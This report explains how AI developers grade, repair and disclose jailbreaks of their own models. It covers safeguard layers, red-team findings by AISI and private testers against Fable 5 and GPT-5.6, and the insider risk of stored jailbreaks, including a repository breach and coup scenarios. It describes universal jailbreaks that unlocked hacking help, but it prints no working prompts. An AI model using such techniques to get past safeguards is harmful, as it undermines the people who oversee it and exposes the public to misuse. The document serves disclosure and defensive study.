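# How AI developers handle and disclose known jailbreaks of their own models

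## What a jailbreak is and when a developer knows of one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer has taken to stop misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies behind the most capable chatbots and coding assistants forbid uses such as building biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and they back these bans with technical safeguards. Someone who finds a jailbreak can obtain output the developer meant to withhold. The finder may work for the developer, for a government testing body or independently.

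Microsoft's security researchers define a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail (Kumari, *Explained*). How much the failure matters depends on what the safeguards were for. For example, some people coax Anthropic's model Claude into revealing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a user's first message. Anthropic does not try to prevent this because it publishes those instructions itself.

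A harder disagreement is over which safeguards have to fail. In June 2026 a researcher posted what he presented as a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. A company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not a jailbreak. According to the company, the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing despite its own refusals, a longstanding weakness of nearly all language models, while the separate systems that guard against the worst uses stayed in place. On the broad definition above, he did have a jailbreak, but only of one layer. A company that reserves the word for a breach of every layer will count fewer jailbreaks than its critics do, so anyone who claims "a jailbreak of Fable 5" also needs to specify which layers the technique got past.

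### The layers a jailbreak must pass

The outermost safeguard is limiting who can use a model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the general public. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. An attacker without a partner's account has to start with Fable 5.

The next safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Developers also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the user's requests and the model's outputs and block what they classify as harmful. Some classifiers also read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user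 gets a notice and an older, less capable model answers instead.

The last layer works after the conversation has ended. Developers search stored traffic for patterns of misuse and ban the accounts responsible, so an attacker can get an answer and still lose the account. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes all the layers together as defence in depth, in which no layer is perfect alone but the combination is meant to make misuse very difficult.

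The layers do not cover every subject equally. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that some monitoring systems guard against only one category of request, usually leaving others much more exposed. Its testers often found jailbreaks far more easily outside biological misuse, and models answered some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can strip out the refusal training and switch off the classifiers with little effort, and the developer cannot patch a copy that runs on someone else's machine.

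### The safety margin, and narrow and universal jailbreaks

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and a developer that wants fewer misses has to accept more wrongful blocks. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

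In July 2026 Anthropic published the four classes into which its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests.

| Class of request | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as safety margin |
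| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably an error |

The second row shows why requests are hard to classify. Writing an exploit can be a crime or a contracted service depending on the setting, and the request may be worded the same way in either case.

The margin also means that a prompt can get past the classifier and obtain only something from the third row, which Anthropic blocked as a precaution and is not very worried about. The company calls this a minor jailbreak. At the end of June 2026, it put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in that category, including the one that had led to the model's suspension that month. Anthropic made this classification itself, based on its own line between margin and real harm.

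Jailbreaks differ mainly in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new technique for each one. Anthropic considers most narrow jailbreaks to be of low to moderate severity, even when the behaviour they unblock is harmful, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do with them.

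Organisations differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. For AISI, a universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. For CNAS, the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. The nonprofit FAR.AI, which tests AI safeguards, sets a numerical threshold in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. A technique that worked on nearly all harmful chemistry requests and nothing else would meet FAR.AI's threshold, though a reader of CNAS might expect something broader. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different organisations are therefore hard to compare.

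### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Much of the vocabulary for handling jailbreaks comes from software security, but it fits imperfectly. Programmers can often trace an ordinary software vulnerability to a faulty line of code, correct the line and release a patch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, which makes the model's flaws harder to identify precisely, though they can still be easy to exploit. According to CNAS, training on many examples produces an approximate boundary between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly to new prompts, and an attacker can keep looking for places where the boundary is wrong.

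A jailbreak has no single line of code to correct, and one technique comes in many variants. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques in different ways and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It counted 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on one of them, Grok 4.5. These are probably not 448 separate weaknesses, since the attacks share techniques. But with so many variants, blocking the exact prompt in a report may achieve little.

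A jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on another's. *Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points to the prevalence of jailbreaks and other flaws that transfer between providers' systems, and argues for shared infrastructure to distribute reports of them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for people who run vulnerability disclosure programmes, likewise treats universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than one vendor's bug. But transfer is far from automatic. The FAR.AI search that succeeded hundreds of times on two models found no universal jailbreak on the other two, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

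Fixing a jailbreak can also make a model less useful to honest users, which a good software patch does not do. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique behind the June suspension, and it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The developer has to decide how many of these false alarms its customers should put up with, and for a minor jailbreak it may reasonably accept only a few.

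People in the field disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has justified leaving them out of its disclosure programme by saying that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reject this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) Both sides can be right, because a developer may be able to block a reported technique and its close variants quickly without fixing the underlying weakness, the inexact boundary. Anthropic allows for the possibility that a jailbreak has no near-term fix because it exploits a fundamental capability of the model.

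Anthropic also says that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Test results support this. AISI's report, which covered models released up to October 2025, said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Two newer models withstood FAR.AI's search, but FAR.AI calls its method basic and its result a lower bound on the models' vulnerability. Within days, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were citing a universal jailbreak that had gotten one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan still found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

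The safest assumption is that every deployed model has jailbreaks. Its developer probably knows of some of them at any given time, because it keeps learning of new ones and fixes take time. This is an inference, since developers do not publish running lists of known jailbreaks.

### From discovery to disclosure

A finding can pass through six stages. Someone discovers the jailbreak, and the developer reproduces it, grades it, mitigates it, retests the repaired system and discloses what happened. Not every finding reaches the last stage, and the order can vary.

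Developers try to reproduce a reported jailbreak early because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and one alarming screenshot could be a fluke. CNAS has proposed a standing process for the US government in which officials would reproduce a reported attack and its variants, then try it on other companies' models. Grading means deciding how serious the finding is, and until recently each developer used its own judgment. Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, followed in November with a draft that it advised people not to rely on yet, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) reports.

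Mitigation can mean a new classifier, further training of the model or tighter limits on who may use it. Retesting checks whether the fix stops variants of the original prompt as well as the prompt itself. Outsiders can help with this, and Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with US government partners so that they can test them independently. Disclosure can mean telling a government agency in confidence, warning a competitor or publishing a description of the jailbreak. A developer may tell an agency well before it has a fix and never publish a description.

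The standard procedure in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor gets an agreed period to repair it (the embargo), and publication follows. The Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center in the United States has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. Because it can notify every affected vendor during the embargo, no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have backed extending this approach to AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Transluce, an outside evaluator, already has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* under which it tells the developer first about a universal jailbreak and normally publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It handles most other flaws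 in a model's behaviour case by case, partly because some have no specific fix that the developer could make during an embargo.

### Known and open jailbreaks

A jailbreak is known if the developer has received or found it and can reproduce it. A known jailbreak is open if it still works on a deployed model. A repair that holds up under retesting closes the jailbreak only on the repaired model. AISI found that companies choose which of their systems get the strongest safeguards, so a jailbreak that no longer works on a flagship model may remain open on another model the same company sells.

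"The developer" in that definition is an organisation, which may not know what one of its employees knows. Suppose a customer of an invented company, Larkfield AI, tells the help desk on a Friday that a certain prompt makes the company's model produce working malware. Dana, who answers the message, tries the prompt, and it works. She forwards it to an engineer she knows, who is on leave, and closes the ticket. On Tuesday a journalist asks whether Larkfield is aware of any working jailbreaks. The spokesperson asks the team that maintains the classifiers. The team has heard of none, so the spokesperson honestly says no.

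Dana knows of the jailbreak and can reproduce it, but the people who could grade or repair it cannot reproduce it. Larkfield may lose the knowledge if she leaves. For practical purposes, Larkfield will know of the jailbreak once someone whose job is to act on it has a working copy and there is a record that others can find.

Outsiders cannot easily tell a company in Larkfield's position from one that has read the report and decided to do nothing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for reporting safety problems with its models. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. It is unclear from his account whether anyone at the company opened the message or reproduced the jailbreak.

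## Jailbreaks found in testing before release and how they are published

Developers find many jailbreaks before releasing a model by attacking it themselves and inviting others to do the same. Some of the results appear in the system card, a document the developer publishes with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The system cards of 2026 are probably the best public evidence of what a company knew about jailbreaks when it launched a model, though the companies write the cards and choose what to include.

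### Who attacks the model, and what they can see

Companies now automate much of their internal search for jailbreaks. To test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic built an attacking agent from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7, an internal version without the training or filters that make a model refuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the agent had up to 400 turns to get its target to complete a short hacking task, and it could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't think the 5% indicates a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and also had legitimate uses.

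Outside firms get very different amounts of access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026. OpenAI gave them a connection that behaved like the product but also showed the classifiers' verdicts in real time and the written reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block. Testers can find weak points much faster with this information, which real attackers don't have, so the time testers needed is not a good estimate of how long a criminal would take.

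Most of Anthropic's contractors worked on a stand-in, Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very similar to those of Fable 5. One firm, Trajectory Labs, found a strategy that got the stand-in to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written and failed. A public bug bounty on the stand-in drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one. Anthropic cautions against relying too heavily on the bounty result because participants had no programmatic access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, as the company's own attacking agent could.

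AISI has had some of the deepest access. For GPT-5.6, it received the monitor's reasoning, the live classifier labels and the exact wording of the policy the safeguards enforce. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and data on its classifiers (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In return, AISI reports the jailbreaks it finds to the developer, which can then change the safeguards. AISI also supplies a statement of its findings, which Anthropic printed in AISI's words and OpenAI paraphrased.

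The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work. Anthropic reported CAISI's view of Fable 5 on 30 June, writing that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say how many hours the researchers spent, how they designed the tests or how often their attacks succeeded. The endorsement is therefore weaker evidence than AISI's findings on the same model, for which Anthropic published at least the effort and the outcome.

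### Who decides whether the model ships

In every case documented here, the developer decides whether its own safeguards are good enough for general release. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company then decides. Both use an internal report that is longer than the published system card.

AISI's findings inform this decision, but they have not stopped a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after AISI had broken its cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, and Anthropic released Fable 5 while AISI was still attacking it. The US government has had more influence. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after release because of a government order in June 2026.

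A developer can also deny a particular tester access to a model before release. According to Ticong, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The UK's Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. AISI could still examine the model later, but its findings would come too late to change the safeguards before launch. The report concerned only Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gives to selected US organisations, and left open whether AISI had tested the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model.

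### The January 2026 classifier study

Anthropic published its most detailed test of its own safeguards in a research paper rather than a system card. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares how well four versions of the company's classifiers held up against human attackers in a bounty programme. Each attacker had to find a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

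AI graders scored each answer against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeded on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, universal |
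|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the request and the answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first check that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, whose first check reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers attacked the production version for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this version flagged only 0.05% of requests.

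These are good results, but it is easy to read too much into the zeros in the last column. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The third system's zero is therefore partly a result of who took part in the programme. AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI attacked "various versions" of the classifiers, according to the acknowledgements, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

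The counts are also small. If the production version were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. This estimate treats the attempts as independent and equally skilled, which they surely weren't, and the researchers also changed the questions and payments between rounds. The production version is probably stronger, but one vulnerability is too little evidence to tell by how much.

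The study also found that an attacker who gets past a classifier may end up with a much weaker assistant, because disguising the request or the answer can make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. The researchers were only partly reassured, since the gap between the two figures suggests that someone could design a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

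### AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's results for OpenAI's models concern hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction, and they look much worse for the defender. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses software tools to carry out long, multi-step tasks. AISI's experts took six hours to develop it.

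OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the attack, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without that check. It reported that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from separate campaigns by other outside testers, but those results are not evidence of whether it stopped AISI's attack.

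AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds and reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the system in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

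OpenAI's own search supports the same conclusion. The company used over 700,000 GPU hours (processing time on specialised chips) to look for universal jailbreaks automatically. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a test in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after further repairs. That last result covers only this attack, and the AISI results are a reason not to assume that other attacks would also fail.

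Published jailbreak times do not establish whether safeguards have stopped improving. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Davies (2025) said in December that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI also described a 40-fold increase in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. The times for GPT-5.5 (six hours) and GPT-5.6 ("within hours") show no similar rise, but the times come from different subjects and different levels of access. AISI's attack methods also improved. In February 2026 it published an automated way of searching for jailbreaks, which CNAS credits with making them easier to find again. The times do show that OpenAI's cyber safeguards could not hold off a well-informed expert team for long.

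OpenAI replies that one successful answer does little harm. In its view, serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so the work grows steeply for an attacker who needs a new jailbreak at each turn. This is a reasonable argument for not worrying much about narrow jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to the jailbreaks AISI found, which were universal and in some cases worked over long tasks. Against those, OpenAI has to rely on its other safeguards, such as finding and banning the accounts responsible.

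### Did AISI find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5?

CNAS wrote that AISI had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of the model. The two statements are compatible, and AISI explains why in its statement in the system card.

Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that worked on single-turn queries (one question, one answer) about topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row. It could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but was modifying the attack to try to do so. The CNAS summary doesn't mention that the multi-step attack worked only sometimes or that it was unreliable on complete tasks.

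AISI called its finding "a jailbreak", and Anthropic published the statement without saying whether the jailbreak was universal. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and its test tasks range from a few tool calls to extended work. AISI's attack worked on a range of questions but could not reliably finish long tasks, so it was not universal by this definition. AISI's usual definition requires only that a jailbreak work on a range of malicious requests. The single-turn version arguably met that definition, although AISI did not claim it did.

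CNAS has proposed judging a jailbreak's breadth separately from its depth, meaning how far into a long task it keeps working. This distinction describes AISI's jailbreak better than the word "universal" does, because the jailbreak was fairly broad but still shallow when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic graded every jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, which is harder to accept. The company did not say whether this included AISI's finding. If it did, the grade seems generous for a technique that, by AISI's description, had already produced several malicious steps in a row. Anthropic also did not say how AISI's unfinished attack had turned out in the three weeks since release.

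Before launch, Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They held for long tasks, at least for the roughly two or three days AISI had, but failed within hours for single questions. AISI warned against using these times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

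### Newer models

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model itself, which is one layer of the defence. The tests used attacks that OpenAI had already collected, so the score doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new one. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly more robust across longer tasks, citing its internal and external jailbreak testing.

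In its system card for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This differs from saying it has found no universal jailbreak. Under the grading approach Anthropic proposed in June, severity also depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. If "critical" follows that approach, Anthropic's statement could be true even if there were a universal jailbreak that takes great skill to use. Such changes in wording matter when comparing system cards across releases.

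### What the cards leave out

| Tester and model | Finding | Effort | Retest of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak, cyber | Six hours | AISI unable to verify the final version |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks in every round, cyber | Often hours | No result for the final fixes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Best universal jailbreak from an automated search | Part of 700,000 GPU hours | Success rate fell from 10% to zero |
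| AISI, Fable 5 | Jailbreak that partly worked on agentic tasks, cyber | Hours, then about two days | No fix described |

The 2026 cards are fairly open about whether outsiders broke the safeguards, in which domain and with how much effort. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting that AISI succeeded in every round, since it had little commercial reason to do so. But no entry in the table includes a description of the technique precise enough to repeat, the number of jailbreaks still open at launch or the time each repair took. The GPT-5.6 card allows only a rough bound on repair time. The private testers started on 3 June, OpenAI says it had mitigated all their findings before launch, and the card is dated 9 July, so no repair can have taken much more than five weeks.

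There are strong reasons to withhold the technique. OpenAI says its card is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report and omits details that could help attackers. Fixing a jailbreak does not make the technique safe to publish. AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks after OpenAI had dealt with the ones AISI reported, so publishing even a blocked attack could help someone develop another.

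It is harder to judge whether developers should withhold the number of open jailbreaks. Attackers would learn from the number that a search is likely to succeed, but OpenAI already says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. A better objection is that the number would be misleading. Variants of one technique could inflate it, and a company that searched for 700,000 GPU hours would look worse than one that hardly searched. A developer could avoid most of these problems by stating whether any serious jailbreak reported before launch still worked on launch day. OpenAI came close to doing this for the jailbreaks its four private testers reported. Anthropic made no such statement about AISI's finding.

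Developers have much less reason to leave out repair times and retest results. Learning that a company took nine days to close a jailbreak that no longer works is of little use to an attacker, but it shows customers and regulators how long the next one might stay open. Retest results matter even more, because "mitigated" can mean that the developer blocked a jailbreak completely or only made it less reliable. OpenAI published success rates for its own automated attack before and after the repair without revealing how the attack worked, so it could presumably do the same for AISI's.

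Some details are too sensitive for a public card but could still be shared with someone outside the company. OpenAI has already shown selected third parties biological threat scenarios that it considers too hazardous to publish. It could share its list of unresolved jailbreaks in the same way, so that they could check whether the public summary is fair.

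## Who inside the company holds working jailbreaks

A developer has good reasons to keep a working jailbreak even after repairing the model. Engineers need examples of attacks to train classifiers, and a summary of the technique is a poor substitute for the actual prompts. Anthropic must have had such examples when it trained the classifier that blocks the technique behind the June suspension. Testers also need the prompts to check whether a repair works and whether the next model has the same weakness.

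A developer that tests seriously will build up a collection of jailbreaks, and some of them may still work on a model it sells. Several kinds of staff have to handle the collection, and any of these people could misuse it, lose it or take some of it to another job.

### Where staff keep them

Developers' published accounts of their testing establish that some of these collections exist, but the contents of each are mostly inferred from its purpose.

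| Place | Evidence that jailbreaks end up there | Probable contents |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team reports | AISI and private testing firms report findings to developers | The technique, example prompts and the model's answers |
| Training data for classifiers | Anthropic trained a classifier against a reported technique | Many variants of each attack, plus harmless requests to allow |
| Test suites | OpenAI scores new models on attacks it has collected | Attacks in a form that a program can run automatically |
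| Chat channels and email | No direct evidence, but likely in any office | Prompts and screenshots that colleagues send one another |
| Individual memory | Unavoidable | The idea behind an attack, and short prompts word for word |

It is much harder to establish who can read a company's records of jailbreaks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks developers to report roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access to internal models. The guide acknowledges that its recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also asks for the approximate number and seniority of the people with access. Both requests concern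 access to models rather than to records of jailbreaks. Developers probably don't routinely publish the narrower figure if researchers are still asking for the broader one, so an outsider probably can't find out how many people at a given company can read its jailbreaks.

A company with strict insider controls may still publish little about them, because a malicious employee could use a description of the access rules and monitoring to get around them. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send details of their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex.

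Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders, and that defending against them would take more investment than it had yet made. The statement is about insiders in general and does not mention jailbreak records, but a company that cannot reliably stop such insiders from taking a model probably can't stop them from taking those records.

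Some people who hold working jailbreaks don't work for the developer, so even a complete list of employees with access would omit them. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers at AISI and CAISI found universal jailbreaks while attacking classifiers that were not public. Private testing firms presumably have notes on their own findings.

### How a developer loses control of a jailbreak

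A company can most easily lose control of a jailbreak by failing to record it. Dana, the help-desk worker at the invented company Larkfield AI, forwarded a working jailbreak to an engineer on leave and closed the ticket. Nobody restricted access to the prompt because the people responsible for doing so didn't know it existed. Copies remain in her sent mail, in the engineer's inbox and with the customer who reported it. There is even less of a trace when an engineer stumbles on a jailbreak while working on something else, tries it twice and moves on.

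When employees leave, the company can take back their laptops and close their accounts, but the employees still remember what they learned. An NDA can forbid them to share it, though the company would struggle to notice if they did. The knowledge loses value as the developer changes its safeguards, but perhaps slowly. Trajectory Labs needed only five days to adapt its older strategy to Anthropic's newer safeguards. A former employee working alone might take longer, but would still be well ahead of someone starting from nothing.

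Contractors pose a similar problem, and the developer has less control over how they store what they find. It can write rules on storage and deletion into the contract, but it mostly has to trust the contractor to follow them. A testing firm may also work for several developers, and a jailbreak its staff find in one client's model sometimes works on another's.

Finally, someone can break in and steal the records.

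### The breach of OpenAI's repository

In July 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a three-person security company, reached OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They had permission to look for flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty. According to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), they started with a bug in OpenAI's community forum and then took over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave them access to the repository, which holds the code for many projects. The researchers submitted one harmless proposed change as proof and stopped.

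OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid the researchers $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. The researchers used a version of Anthropic's Claude that relaxes some restrictions on hacking for approved security researchers. A criminal without that approval might have needed a jailbreak or a different tool to get the same help.

Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading OpenAI's source code, while Digital Trends' *Security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI* says they browsed files. OpenAI reviewed the access and found that they had read a limited amount of code and information about private repositories, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库*, 2026). These accounts may be compatible if the researchers opened some files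 on the way to submitting their change but did not study them. OpenAI's review is probably the best guide, because the company could check its own access records.

None of these accounts mentions jailbreaks, and there is no evidence that the researchers saw or took any. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Yicai that the repository holds much of the code behind the company's algorithms and software, but not the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It is unknown whether the repository also contains collected jailbreaks. It would be a natural place for test suites, which are partly code, but OpenAI may well keep anything this sensitive elsewhere.

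The breach shows that a small team could get into an internal store at a leading developer within days. For jailbreaks, employees' accounts may matter as much as the repository, because if colleagues send one another working prompts in chat, securing the repository doesn't protect those copies. Hacktron's researchers wrote that they could in theory have also reached services such as Slack and email, which people can connect to ChatGPT and Codex, though they did not try.

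A jailbreak is also easier to steal than a model. The weights of a leading model fill very large files, and a security team can watch for unusually large transfers. A jailbreak may fit on one page, which an intruder could copy by hand. However, the thief has to use the jailbreak on a model that the developer runs and can repair, while the developer has no such control over stolen weights.

OpenAI seems to have taken the wider problem seriously. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had at one point moved about 25% of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they had found and fixed some serious problems, according to Yicai. This also means the forum bug was not the only serious weakness.

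### What an insider could do with a jailbreak

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, makes the most extreme argument about insiders. It starts from the possibility that AI will surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. If many groups had such systems, they could keep one another in check. The danger arises when only a few people have them, and Forethought thinks those people are most likely to be company executives and senior officials. Developers will probably restrict their most dangerous systems, even for ordinary employees. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, and employees would find it hard to refuse.

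A jailbreak could give someone this kind of access without anyone's permission. Forethought makes the general point that if nobody is supposed to have a dangerous capability, it is essential that nobody can get around the guardrails, because otherwise a single actor could obtain it alone. Its recommendations focus on models without guardrails and AI systems with hidden loyalties, so applying the argument to a company's collection of known jailbreaks is an inference. Forethought was also writing about AI far more capable than the systems available when it published the argument in April 2025.

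Even if the argument is right, jailbreaks probably matter least for the people Forethought worries about most. A chief executive who can order staff to hand over a model without safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak. Jailbreaks are more useful to mid-level employees who can use the company's best model but can't change the rules for using it.

Delaney and colleagues discuss jailbreaks directly and have more ordinary insiders in mind. They sort the evidence on insider threats into means, motive and opportunity, and count jailbreaks among the means because getting past a model's filters increases what an insider can do with it. They want developers to report whether internal models refuse clearly harmful instructions from authorised staff, along with the results of tests in which someone tries to extract weapons information or disable safety features. They present this as a risk that companies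 should assess, not as something an employee has already done.

Their concern is how easily an insider could jailbreak the model, which is a separate question from whether the insider already knows a jailbreak. Knowing one saves the time it would take to find it. AISI's experts needed only six hours to find one against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and a determined insider with the right skills might put in that time. The saving is much larger against stronger safeguards, such as Anthropic's production classifiers. A company's stored jailbreaks therefore become more valuable to a thief or a rogue employee as its safeguards improve.

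Developers use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. During such a period, an employee with access only to a version with safeguards could try a known jailbreak on a model more capable than anything the public can use.

### Why use a jailbreak when there are helpful-only models?

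An employee who can already use a helpful-only model has little reason to use a jailbreak. In a passage that Forethought quotes from the system card for o3-mini, a model from early 2025, OpenAI wrote that it trains some research models not to refuse even when the answer would be unsafe. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic kept helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview during training and used one in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Anthropic also tested helpful-only versions on influence operations, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

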